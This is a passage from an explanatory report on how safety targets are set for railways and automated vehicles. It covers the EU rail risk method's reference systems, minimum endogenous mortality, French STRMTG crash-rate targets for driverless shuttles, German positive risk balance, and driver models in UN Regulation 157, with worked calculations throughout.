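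These limits allow two exceptions, both of which return to the existing railway as the baseline. A member state can impose a stricter limit through a national rule to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer can use a more lenient limit for a specific hazard if it demonstrates that this will not reduce the country's existing level of safety.

### How similar is similar enough?

The European Commission did not define "similar" in the regulation. The proposer chooses the reference system and, unless the law designates an assessment body, appoints the one that checks the choice. That body may belong to the proposer's company. If it objects, the proposer decides whether and how to act on its conclusions, but must justify any disagreement in writing.

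The choice of reference system can matter a great deal. Suppose an operator wants to withdraw the guards from its trains and leave the drivers to work alone, a change that also appears in Jovicic's collection. It could compare the new service with the same line when it had guards, which has the same platforms, traffic and weather, or with another line where drivers already work alone, which has more similar driver tasks. If guards prevent accidents, the second line may well give a more lenient baseline. Section 2.4 does not require the operator to try both. The rule for explicit estimates is stricter, because minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. A similar rule for reference systems would remove much of the problem.

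The loose wording makes sense, however, because similarity only makes a system eligible as a reference, and the proposer still has to deal with every deviation. If the two systems had to be identical, the cable loop could not have served as a reference for radio. The regulation is stricter about mutual recognition, where a company reuses an accepted assessment instead of producing a new one, and the functional, operational and environmental conditions must be "the same". As with the French procedure, though, the proposer can only deal with the differences that engineers have noticed.

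Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) write in *CSM Review vision document*, a report for the EU's rail agency, that the sector still struggles to apply risk-based standards after 20 years of EU legislation. They want the method revised to remove "areas of interpretation", and suggest better training with concrete examples in railway experts' own languages.

### The revision expected in 2026

As of late June 2026, the EU had not adopted a revised regulation. According to the Swedish transport agency's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, 2026), the member states' rail safety committee backed a draft mandate on 24 June for the EU's rail agency to review this method and several related ones. The agency would then have to draw up a work plan and a recommendation before any new wording could become law. *Guidance on the Common Safety Method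 for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*, from Britain's rail safety and standards body (RSSB), mentions a further review planned for towards the end of 2026, after an "updated CSM REA regulation" is released. This may mean a British regulation, since Britain has had its own legal framework since leaving the EU.

The planned EU revision mostly concerns other parts of the method, such as the distinction between significant and non-significant changes and the duties of companies that share or transfer risks. Michiels and Spanhoff do not propose changing the process in the first annex, which includes section 2.4, so the conditions for a reference system may well stay the same.

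The review may have more effect on who checks the comparisons. At the June meeting, one member state complained that there was no clear legal basis for coordinating and supervising assessment bodies. The Commission replied that the proposed amendment went beyond the mandate, but it later added an analysis of these bodies' role.

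## Minimum endogenous mortality, which takes natural death rates as the baseline

Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new technical system must not noticeably raise the death rate of the people least likely to die, children and young adolescents. That rate is the baseline, so MEM needs no reference system. It gives the strictest limit because the same added risk is a larger proportion of a low death rate than of a high one.

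MEM belongs to a German tradition of deriving safety targets from death rates. Krappinger (1981) discussed accepted death rates and whether they could determine how safe a ship has to be in *Wo liegen die Grenzen der Sicherheit in der Schiffstechnik*, a lecture to engineers in Darmstadt. Haugen and Rausand describe MEM as a criterion that Germany applies to transport systems. CENELEC included it in an annex to the 1999 edition of the rail standard EN 50126.

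### From a death rate to a limit

Haugen and Rausand derive the limit as follows:

1. Count the deaths due to "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself, entertainment and sport. They call the resulting death rate endogenous mortality.
2. Find the age group with the lowest rate. In developed countries this is ages 5 to 15.
3. Set that group's rate, the minimum endogenous mortality, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 1 in 5,000.
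4. Allow a new transport system to add at most 10⁻⁵ per person per year, or 1 in 100,000.

The last step amounts to dividing by 20:

2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵

The usual explanation for the divisor of 20 is that about twenty technical systems act on a person at once, so each may use a twentieth of the total. Haugen and Rausand give the two rates without the divisor. In *A possible universal approach for risk assessments*, Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter (2016) explain how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways assesses risk. They set the passenger limit at one twentieth of MEM but do not say why.

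Dividing 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 20 makes sense if it is a budget that all technical systems share. But the rule also limits how much a new system may add to the existing rate, and on that reading 10⁻⁵ is an increase of 5%. One such increase might escape notice, but twenty would double the death rate.

The sources also disagree about which deaths to count. "Endogenous" normally means "arising from within", which suggests disease, but Haugen and Rausand count deaths from technology and leisure. Koopman compares the added risk with the population's overall death rate. The choice matters a great deal when updating the baseline.

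### Accidents that kill many people

CENELEC's 2007 guide supplements MEM with a curve for "differential risk aversion", which lowers the tolerable individual risk as the number of people a single accident could kill goes up. For example, if such a curve cut the limit tenfold for accidents with hundreds of deaths, each passenger's yearly risk from them could be at most 10⁻⁶.

The child's death rate does not justify a stricter limit for accidents that kill many people. It measures individual risk, and a passenger who dies is harmed equally whether or not 300 others die too. The stricter limit has to be justified by society's greater fear of disasters, or by the damage they do beyond the individual deaths.

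The Swiss method handles the two concerns in separate steps. It first checks each person's risk against the cap, then uses a cost-benefit test to decide whether further safety measures are worthwhile. Only the second step gives large accidents extra weight, multiplying their risk by 0.8 times the square root of their severity. One accident with 100 deaths therefore counts as much as 1,000 accidents with one death each. Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of weighting is controversial.

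### From a yearly limit to a hazard rate

An engineer who designs a door controller cannot do much with a limit in deaths per person per year. The engineer needs a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure. In the simplest case, the two are related like this:

individual risk per year = hazard rate × hours of exposure per year × chance of death

*Ein Beitrag zur ganzheitlichen Sicherheitsbetrachtung des Bahnsystems* (Anders, 2008) gives the example of a railway line where rocks fall once in ten years. A weekend commuter passes the spot 100 times a year, takes 4 seconds each time, and dies if the rocks hit. The commuter is exposed for 400 seconds a year, which gives a yearly risk of death slightly over 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of the MEM limit.

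To get a tolerable hazard rate, we run the calculation backwards. Suppose a new train has a controller that keeps its doors locked between stations, and the hazard is that it unlocks a door while the train is moving. We assume that:

- The person at risk is a commuter who spends 250 hours a year on such trains.
- The hazard arises at a steady rate and can harm only people who are on board at that moment.
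- Each time it arises, each person on board has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling out and dying.
- The 10⁻⁵ limit covers the whole railway, and this function gets 1% of it, or 10⁻⁷ a year.

The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻⁷ ÷ (250 × 0.001), or 4 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour of one train. A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year could have two such failures a year. The hourly rate is four times the European Commission's design target for failures that could directly kill at least one person.

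The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Tolerable hazard rate per train-hour |
|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The person at risk is an attendant, on board 1,500 hours a year | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The chance of death is 1 in 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The function gets the railway's entire limit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The strictest and most lenient results differ by a factor of 1,000, even though the MEM limit is the same in every row. A claim that a door "meets MEM" therefore means little unless the designer states who is exposed, for how long, how often the hazard kills, and how much of the limit other hazards already take up.

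### Updating the baseline

The reference rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is too high for western Europe today, where roughly 1 in 10,000 people at these ages die each year from all causes. With the same divisor, this lower rate reduces the limit to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the door controller's tolerable hazard rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

If only deaths from technology and leisure count, as in Haugen and Rausand's definition, the baseline must be lower still. If they made up a fifth of all deaths at these ages, the limit would be 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the usual figure. The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is higher than even the present death rate from all causes, so it can't be a current estimate of technological deaths alone.

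Regularly updating the baseline would have odd effects if it covers all causes of death. A better treatment for childhood leukaemia would tighten the limit for trains, and a deadly epidemic among children would relax it, although neither has anything to do with trains. Counting only technological deaths avoids this, but then the baseline depends on how safe existing technology is, much as it does under GAME. A regulator can also keep 10⁻⁵ as a workable absolute limit, but should then defend it as one, since a child's death rate no longer supports it.

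### Twenty of what?

The divisor is harder to update because counting technical systems requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. A schoolchild's morning might involve a gas boiler, a lift, a bicycle, a bus and several sets of traffic lights. The original baseline gives a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with 50 systems instead of 20, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 10.

A developer who can choose the system boundary can also choose how strict the limit is. If a railway counts as one system, the limit allows all its hazards together to add 10⁻⁵. If its doors, brakes, signals and 97 other functions each count as a system, the limit allows them to add 10⁻³ in total, which is five times the reference death rate from which the limit was derived.

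Swiss practice shows how to prevent this. *Handbuch „Akzeptanz individueller Risiken“* (Baeriswyl, Hitz and colleagues, 2013), a manual from the Swiss transport office and two railway companies, explains how to show that a planned measure creates no unacceptable individual risk. Its formula for passengers uses data on all Swiss rail traffic, and a company may not substitute its own data because the individual limit applies to the railway system as a whole.

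The formula also accounts for repeated copies of the same equipment. In one example, a set of high-speed points, where trains switch tracks, causes an expected 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ passenger deaths a year. Each day 160 trains pass over it, carrying an average of 140 passengers each. The railway expects to install such points every 25 km, so the assessor counts two sets on a standard 50 km stretch. Their combined risk is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per passenger per exposure, below the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Six equally safe sets on the same stretch would exceed the limit.

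In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, Grazebrook (2013) similarly argues that a function on every train carriage should have a stricter limit on dangerous failures than one with only a few copies worldwide. Grazebrook also wants the limit to depend on the benefit, and would not accept the same risk for a marketing activity as for something of great value to society. MEM has no term for benefit, so it could allow a video advertisement that distracts drivers the same risk as an ambulance.

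### Passengers, staff and bystanders

The child's death rate gives one limit for everyone, but the Swiss Federal Railways use several. Bianco and colleagues set the limit for train drivers at 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the passenger limit. They base it on typical accidents at work and note that a driver can do more to prevent an accident than a commuter can. In their experience, individual risks are usually acceptable for passengers and more often unacceptable for railway workers.

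Control and choice are also the main reasons to separate passengers from bystanders. Anders cites research that found people accept up to a thousand times more individual risk when they choose it, as skydivers and mountaineers do. Someone who lives beside a railway has less choice than someone who buys a ticket, and may get no benefit from the trains. This is a reason to give bystanders a stricter limit than passengers, or at least not a more lenient one.

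Separate limits create a problem, however, when one person has two roles. A child who lives beside the line and takes the train to school is both a bystander and a passenger. If each role has its own allowance of 10⁻⁵, the railway may add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to that child's risk. Under MEM's starting point, the two risks should be added together, though the part the child cannot avoid can still have a lower limit. The Swiss passenger formula does not add the two risks. It applies only to people inside the train and excludes boarding, alighting and level crossings.

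### When a better system fails and a worse one passes

MEM caps individual risk whatever the predecessor achieved, whereas GAME starts from the safety of an existing system. The two can therefore give opposite answers. According to the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics*, train passengers in the EU have a risk of about 0.09 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, and the risk for car occupants is about 28 times as high. For someone who travels 10,000 km a year, we get:

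| System | Yearly risk of death | Within the MEM limit of 10⁻⁵? | As safe as its predecessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cars | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | No | – |
| New cars, half as deadly | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | No | Yes |
| Existing trains | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | – |
| New trains, ten times as deadly | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes | No |

A regulator who applied MEM alone would reject the new cars and keep the old ones, which kill twice as many people per kilometre. The regulator would also accept the new trains, although they would undo most of railways' safety gains. MEM is more useful as a check alongside a comparison, because it can show that the reference system was itself too dangerous.

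An individual cap also puts no fixed limit on the total number of deaths. If a system exposed each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants to an annual risk of death of 10⁻⁵, it would kill about 4,500 people a year. Railway accidents killed 750 people in the EU in 2024, including people who were not on a train, according to Eurostat. Carmakers have a similar problem with functions that millions of drivers use. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a conference preview, describes a talk arguing that MEM, GAMAB and other known criteria are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature, safety-critical car systems. The talk proposes "effectively no fleet incidents" as the target instead.

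German engineers also use criteria other than MEM. Braband (2009) describes a German pre-standard for judging safety defects that uses "at least the same safety" as its criterion.

For shunting staff, who move wagons around stations and yards, the Swiss manual sets a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year if a change raises the individual's total risk, but 10⁻³ if the risk falls or stays the same. Baeriswyl and colleagues explain that the railway should not have to abandon an improvement because it misses the stricter limit.

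In one example, two tracks in a station are so close together that passing trains endanger the shunting staff. A proposed measure would reduce expected deaths from 0.022 to 0.001 a year. The most exposed worker's total risk would fall about tenfold, to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the stricter limit but below the more lenient one, so the measure passes. At another station, a change that raised a shunter's risk to the same level would fail, even though the two workers would face equal danger and only the previous conditions at their stations differed.

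## How French crash statistics become a safety target for automated vehicles

A driverless shuttle may have no acceptable reference system under GAME, but French crash statistics can still provide a baseline. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) gives average crash rates for French roads and public transport, and explains how to use them to set the maximum crash rate allowed for an automated road transport system. The method works only for hazards with good enough accident data. Collisions qualify because French police fill in a form for every injury crash they deal with.

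STRMTG describes the rates as indicative. A designer can combine several of them to match a route, or use other data after showing that those data are recognised, statistically representative and better suited to the service. The applicant therefore proposes the target and supplies the evidence for meeting it, and an independent assessor evaluates both.

### From crash records to targets

STRMTG calculated the rates by dividing the number of injury crashes in 2015–2019 by the distance vehicles drove. On motorways, for example, there were 1.89 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per km, or 1.89 per billion km. A crash counts as fatal if somebody dies within thirty days. The three road categories cover vehicles of all types, and "other roads" range from city streets to country roads. The public transport figures come from the urban networks of the Paris region and 52 other areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

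The raw rates need two corrections. A comparison with a register of road casualties in the Rhône area showed that police records miss many non-fatal crashes. STRMTG therefore multiplies the non-fatal rates by 2.9 for motorways and 3.4 for other roads, but considers this correction irrelevant to public transport. It then multiplies every rate, fatal and non-fatal, by 0.2 to represent both a competent and careful driver and the EU's goal of reducing road casualties.

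| Crashes per billion km | Fatal, recorded | Fatal, target | Non-fatal, recorded | Correction for missing crashes | Non-fatal, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 0.38 | 38.9 | 2.9 | 22.6 |
| National roads | 7.92 | 1.58 | 91.8 | 3.4 | 62.4 |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 1.26 | 107 | 3.4 | 72.8 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.68 | 577 | 1 | 115 |

The corrections to the non-fatal rates partly cancel out. On other roads, the target is 80% below the estimated true rate but only 32% below the recorded one. An operator who uses this target has to count every injury crash, including those the police never hear about. Otherwise a system could appear to meet the target while having more than three times as many crashes as the target permits.

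The data are also several years old, but newer figures for major roads don't clearly show that the baseline is out of date. *Indicateurs Nationaux d’Accidents* (Monfront, 2026) reports crash counts and traffic for 2022–2024, which work out to about 1.7 fatal crashes per billion km on motorways and dual-carriageway national roads combined. That calculation includes only 78% of crashes, and if the missing ones were fatal just as often, the rate would be about 2.2. The older figure of 1.89 lies between the two, though the road categories don't match exactly.

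### Bus or car?

Comparing a shuttle with public transport rather than cars affects the target more than any change in the data since 2019. A shuttle compared with urban public transport is allowed 5.68 fatal crashes per billion km, while one compared with traffic on other roads is allowed 1.26, a limit 4.5 times stricter. A shuttle with 3 fatal crashes per billion km would therefore meet only the public transport target. That target is just 10% below the uncorrected average for other roads, even though it is supposed to represent careful driving and future safety goals.

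STRMTG classes the three road categories as individual mobility, so a robotaxi belongs with cars and a shuttle on a fixed bus route belongs with public transport. A shared shuttle that passengers order by phone could plausibly belong with either. The public transport rate suits a city that wants to replace its buses, but residents who currently drive have good reason to ask how the shuttle compares with the individual mobility rate.

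For non-fatal crashes, the choice makes much less difference. The public transport target is 1.6 times the target for other roads, although the recorded rates differ by a factor of 5.4. The gap narrows because STRMTG corrects only the road figures for crashes the police miss. The guide does not explain why the correction is irrelevant to public transport. If the police miss bus crashes too, the non-fatal target for a shuttle is stricter than STRMTG intends.

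The high rate for public transport may reflect where buses run, so it doesn't show that buses are more dangerous than cars in the same place. Buses spend much of their time on busy streets with many pedestrians, whereas the figure for other roads includes long stretches of countryside. A rate for cars on bus routes would separate the effect of the vehicle from that of the street, but the guide doesn't give one.

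Part of the gap may also arise because STRMTG counts each road crash once rather than once for each vehicle involved, yet describes the target as the system's maximum probability of being involved in a collision. If fatal crashes on other roads involved 1.5 vehicles on average, the target based on vehicle involvement would be 1.9 per billion km instead of 1.26. The public transport distances come mostly from operators and presumably cover only their own vehicles, so the public transport rate is already close to an involvement rate. On these assumptions, the public transport target would be 3 times the road target instead of 4.5 times.

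### Crashes per vehicle or per passenger

All these targets are per vehicle-kilometre, though STRMTG also accepts operating hours. Neither unit takes account of how many people a vehicle carries. Suppose a city replaces buses that carry 15 people on average with shuttles that carry 3. It needs five times as many vehicle-kilometres to move the same passengers the same distance. If each shuttle just meets the target, which is a fifth of the bus rate, the number of fatal crashes stays exactly the same:

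- Buses: 28.4 ÷ 15 = 1.9 fatal crashes per billion passenger-km
- Shuttles: 5.68 ÷ 3 = 1.9 fatal crashes per billion passenger-km

With only 2 people in each shuttle, the city would have 50% more fatal crashes than before. The occupancy figures are invented, but fatal crashes would increase with any shuttle that carries less than a fifth as many people as the bus it replaces. A service can therefore be less safe overall than the one it replaces, even if each of its vehicles is "at least equivalent".

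STRMTG counts accidents rather than deaths, so a crash that kills ten people counts the same as a crash that kills one. If a situation could kill very many people, such as a large bus catching fire in a long tunnel, the project has to analyse it separately and may need extra precautions, but the numerical target stays the same.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a different measure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as an indicative criterion. A shuttle that averages 18 km/h and just meets the French public transport target would have about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, which almost equals the EU figure if each crash kills one person. If it just met the French target for other roads, the rate would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The public transport target matches the EU figure partly by coincidence, because the two were derived differently. According to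 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the EU figure comes from aggregate accident data and makes no allowance for competent and careful driving. The French target includes that allowance but starts from a much higher crash rate.

### What supports the factor of 0.2?

STRMTG gives two reasons for the factor but does not show a calculation or say how much of the reduction each accounts for. The EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries by 2030. If that goal accounts for a factor of 0.5, careful driving has to account for a factor of 0.4, so a competent and careful driver would have 60% fewer crashes than the average driver. This is only one possible split, and it may count some improvements twice. Countries will reach the EU's goal partly by reducing drunk driving and speeding, and avoiding both is much of what makes a driver careful.

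Using the same factor everywhere is harder to justify. Bus drivers are trained professionals, so their record should need a smaller correction for careful driving than the general public's. If it needed no correction and only the EU's goal applied, the fatal-crash target for public transport would be 14.2 per billion km instead of 5.68. There is also no obvious reason why careful driving should prevent the same proportion of crashes on motorways as in cities, or the same proportion of fatal crashes as minor ones.

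The factor makes more sense as a policy decision than as a measurement, and it fits STRMTG's general caution about new technology. The JRC likewise suggests that manufacturers may consider how little people tolerate crashes involving automated vehicles. A regulator can reasonably demand an 80% reduction for these reasons. But a company that meets the target has not shown that its shuttle drives as well as a careful human, because nobody has shown that careful humans have 80% fewer crashes.

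### From the target to the parts of the vehicle

Before dividing up the target, engineers subtract the share of accidents they cannot analyse numerically. This share includes accidents caused by mechanical failures or staff mistakes, and those that even a competent and careful driver could not reasonably avoid, such as being hit from behind while stopped at a red light. Experts first estimate the share, and the operator must then monitor it in service.

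This deduction makes the target for the electronics stricter, but the total crash rate can still be much higher than the target. Suppose a third of today's fatal public transport crashes, or 9.5 per billion km, are unavoidable and automation does nothing to reduce them. Subtracting a third from the target leaves 3.8 for all other crashes. A system that meets this figure would have a total of 13.3 fatal crashes per billion km, slightly less than half the present rate rather than a fifth of it. STRMTG requires other precautions against the subtracted accidents, but accepts that some will still happen.

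The engineers then divide what remains among hazardous situations, such as driving through a red light. A hazardous situation leads to a crash only if the circumstances are bad enough, so the condition is:

Σ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ target

TFRᵢ is the tolerable rate of hazardous situation i. FRRᵢ, the risk reduction factor, is the chance that the situation ends in a crash. It equals exposure (how often the necessary traffic conditions occur) multiplied by avoidability, which despite its name is the chance that the people involved fail to avoid the crash. In the guide's red-light example, another vehicle is crossing the junction between 1% and 10% of the time, which gives an exposure of 0.1. That vehicle's driver can hardly react in time, so avoidability is 1 and the risk reduction factor is 0.1.

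Each situation's limit is then divided among the functions whose malfunction could cause that situation, and each function's share is split between failures and functional insufficiencies. In a failure, something stops working, such as a circuit board in the brake controller. In a functional insufficiency, everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when the camera software mistakes a red light for a shop sign.

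Suppose running a red light gets 10% of the target, four independent functions could cause it, and each function's limit is split equally between failures and insufficiencies. Leaving out the initial deduction, we get:

| Limit per km | Compared with public transport | Compared with other roads |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fatal crashes from running a red light | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
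| Running a red light | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Malfunctions of each function | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Failures of each function | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 18 km/h, the last row corresponds to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for public transport and 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for other roads. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, the first rate falls in safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and the second in SIL 4, the most demanding level. The choice between bus and car can therefore change how engineers have to build the brake controller.

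The guide's summary of these steps contains what appears to be a misprint. It gives the condition for sharing a limit among functions as TFR < Σ TFDR, where TFDR is the malfunction rate of a function. Taken literally, four functions could each malfunction 3 times per billion km, 12 in total, and satisfy the condition even though the limit for the situation is 5.7. The detailed explanation has the sum equal to TFR, which uses up the whole limit. The correct condition is:

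Σ TFDRᵢⱼ ≤ TFRᵢ

Here j stands for each independent function that can cause situation i. If a malfunction in one function causes a malfunction in another, engineers count only the original one. A function that contributes to several hazardous situations must meet the strictest of the resulting limits.

The numbers become less meaningful at the lowest level. Software errors have no numerical limit, as in the EU's rail method, and STRMTG acknowledges that the "rate" of functional insufficiencies is only a convenient expression. The project has to support that figure with analysis, verification and tests. Exposure often has to be set to 1 for such insufficiencies, because a vehicle that can't handle fog will eventually encounter it.

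### Dangerous spots on the route

STRMTG warns that the target is an average and that meeting it does not excuse a project from dealing with a particularly dangerous spot. Suppose a shuttle has 3 fatal crashes per billion km on 99% of its route, but 200 at a junction that makes up the remaining 1%. Its average is 4.97, below the public transport target, but the rate at the junction is 35 times that target.

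The project could change the layout of the junction or, if the danger comes from the weather, stop the service in those conditions. Where the data are precise enough, STRMTG also allows a target for one kind of accident, such as collisions at junctions, alongside the overall target. This could reveal the problem, unless the route had so many safe junctions that the average risk across them all still met the new target.

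## Positive risk balance and the choice of human driver

The factor of 0.2 in the French targets partly represents a competent and careful driver. German policy also compares automated driving with human driving. Its standard, "positive risk balance", means that automated driving should cause less harm overall, though some documents accept equal harm. The term became prominent through the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge chaired the fourteen-member panel, which included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of Germany's automobile club and consumer federation.

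### What the ethics commission required

Under rule 2 of the commission's twenty rules, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission equated with a positive balance of risks. The same rule sets the eventual goal of preventing harm completely, so manufacturers still have work to do after their systems meet this condition for going on the road.

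Under Rule 3, remaining risks that technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep automated vehicles off the road if the balance is fundamentally positive. The commission expected such risks to persist, especially while automated and ordinary cars share the streets, and compared them to the risk of an airbag inflating wrongly. A death caused by such an airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to make the airbag safe.

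A positive balance does not excuse avoidable risks, however. Rule 5 calls for preventing accidents wherever practically possible, and rule 11 obliges manufacturers to improve vehicles already delivered, where possible and reasonable. In this respect the rules are similar to ALARP.

The commission also ruled out offsetting one victim against another to achieve an overall safety gain. It accepted, however, that programming a system to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered every road user's risk equally.

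Under rule 6, introducing automated vehicles may be an ethical duty if they can prevent harm. But the commission did not think a general gain in safety was enough to justify forcing people to use them, even people who drive more dangerously than the machine.

Rule 2 does not specify which human driving to compare with, how to add up harm, or what area and period to cover, so regulators and engineers had to decide these points. Its wording also allows a decision based on a forecast, since the licence only has to "promise" a reduction in harm.

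### From guidance into law

The commission could only advise, but its central idea entered German law through a 2022 ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions. The ordinance requires test cases suitable for proving that such a vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. This clause doesn't use the phrase "positive risk balance", but it makes the comparison binding. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human ready to take over, may operate in areas that the authorities have approved individually.

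The ordinance does not define which human drivers the vehicle is compared with. Its tests are also poorly suited to showing that the vehicle is safer than human drivers overall. They must cover at least three combinations of parameters, such as speed and distance, for each dangerous scenario the manufacturer has identified. Passing them shows that the vehicle can handle those situations, but the comparison also requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how often human drivers crash in it.

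In international standards, a risk balance is one option among several. Engineers cited ISO/TR 4804, ISO's 2020 technical report on automated driving, as one of the documents that call for proof of a positive risk balance. ISO has since withdrawn the report and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025). The specification's final draft, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), lists "Quantitative risk balance" as one of five example solutions for setting risk acceptance criteria. The examples are in an informative annex, so a developer can follow the specification and use another criterion.

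### Less harm, or no more harm?

The commission called for less harm than human driving, and the German ordinance calls for more safety. Other documents also allow equal safety. *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition* (Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, 2020), a JRC presentation, reproduced a draft in which a UN working group asked for "equal or safer performance than a human driver" and called this a "neutral or positive risk balance". The sentence was in square brackets, which UN negotiators use for text they have not agreed on. Engineers at BMW have also described the principle as "at least as safe" as a human driver, although a system that is exactly as safe has a neutral balance.

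In practice, two crash rates are never exactly equal, so the wording mainly affects how much proof a manufacturer needs. Changing "harm" to "collisions" is less noticeable but can matter more. BMW's engineers summarise the commission's rule as requiring fewer collisions than human drivers cause, and a system could meet that requirement while causing more deaths.

### Which human driver?

The average driver is the easiest reference, because national statistics already cover everyone, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Methode zur Bewertung der Risikobilanz autonomer Fahrzeuge aus Kundensicht* (Potdevin and Nowotka, 2021) uses average human driving in a method that lets vehicle owners and approval authorities evaluate a vehicle's risk balance.

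A car that beats the average can still increase the number of crashes, depending on whose driving it replaces. Suppose that careful drivers cover 80% of a country's kilometres with 1 crash per million km, and risky drivers cover the other 20% with 6. The average is 2. An automated car with 1.8 crashes per million km is 10% better than that, but we get very different results depending on who buys it:

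| Who switches to the automated car | Crashes per million km before | Crashes per million km after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 1.8 |
| Only risky drivers | 6 | 1.8 |
| Only careful drivers | 1 | 1.8 |

The number of crashes falls only if risky drivers account for more than 16% of the kilometres that the car takes over. They account for 20% of all kilometres, so they have to adopt the car almost as readily as everyone else does. If the first buyers are mostly experienced drivers who can afford an expensive car, a 10% advantage over the average may not reduce harm.

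The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to measure because nobody records how many kilometres people drive in that state. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but researchers have to estimate the distance people drive sober and attentive from surveys, roadside tests or cars fitted with cameras.

A careful and competent driver is a stricter reference, and it differs in kind because it describes how people ought to drive. British law, for example, treats driving as careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this standard to one bad overtaking manoeuvre by someone who has driven well for thirty years. Statisticians can't count the crashes of drivers who always meet the standard, because no such group exists, so regulators who want a number have to construct one, as the French did with their factor of 0.2.

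Professional drivers are a real group whose employers often know both their mileage and their crashes. They are an obvious reference for a robotaxi or driverless bus that would replace them. But their records depend on where and when they work, so a taxi driver's crash rate on Saturday nights in a city centre is a poor baseline for a shuttle that runs between a station and an office park on weekday mornings.

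### A driver made of equations

Regulators can also use a mathematical model of a driver as the benchmark instead of real drivers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and at first applied only up to 60 km/h, prohibits an activated system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Regulators use the model to determine which collisions were preventable, so the system must avoid any crash that the modelled driver would have avoided.

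Japan proposed a model of an attentive human driver, which became part of the regulation's material on critical scenarios. The regulation also has a simpler formula for cases where another vehicle cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if, once the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane, the time to collision (TTC) satisfies:

TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. The formula corresponds to a driver who needs 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Braking at that rate removes a speed difference of v over a distance of v² ÷ (2 × 6), which equals v ÷ (2 × 6) seconds of travel at the original closing speed. The reaction time comes on top. The German ordinance uses a similar condition with different values:

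| | Japanese driver model | Formula in UN Regulation 157 | German ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.75 s | 0.35 s | 0.1 s |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach maximum braking | about 0.6 s | none | 0.3 s |
| Shortest TTC at which the system must avoid a crash, closing at 50 km/h | – | 1.51 s | 1.41 s |

The German values in the table apply to vehicles in which all passengers sit and wear seat belts. For vehicles with standing passengers, the ordinance sets the assumed braking at only 2.4 m/s², because harder braking could throw people to the floor, and the shortest TTC rises to 3.05 seconds. The law therefore doesn't require a driverless bus with standing passengers to avoid a collision in some cut-ins where an automated car would have to.

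The long reaction time and strong braking in the Japanese values look human, whereas a reaction time of 0.35 seconds is very quick for a person. Yet in cut-in simulations by Ciuffo and colleagues, the two approaches gave almost equivalent results, and the Japanese driver could prevent slightly fewer crashes.

They also tested Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS calculates the distances a car needs ahead and to the side, and requires it to respond when both become too short. Even with a one-second reaction time, RSS classified considerably more crashes as preventable than either of the other approaches. An important difference is that RSS accounts for a vehicle's sideways movement before it cuts in, while the Japanese model responds only once the vehicle is cutting in. Good drivers also watch for a car drifting towards their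 lane, so a model that only brakes may underestimate them.

Ciuffo and colleagues criticised the Japanese approach as not properly validated and doubted how well its attentive driver represented real drivers. They also objected that a human reference leaves out what current technology could add. Under a human model, a crash counts as unpreventable if no person could have seen the danger, even if radar could have detected it. They proposed treating a crash as unpreventable only if neither the human model nor RSS would have avoided it.

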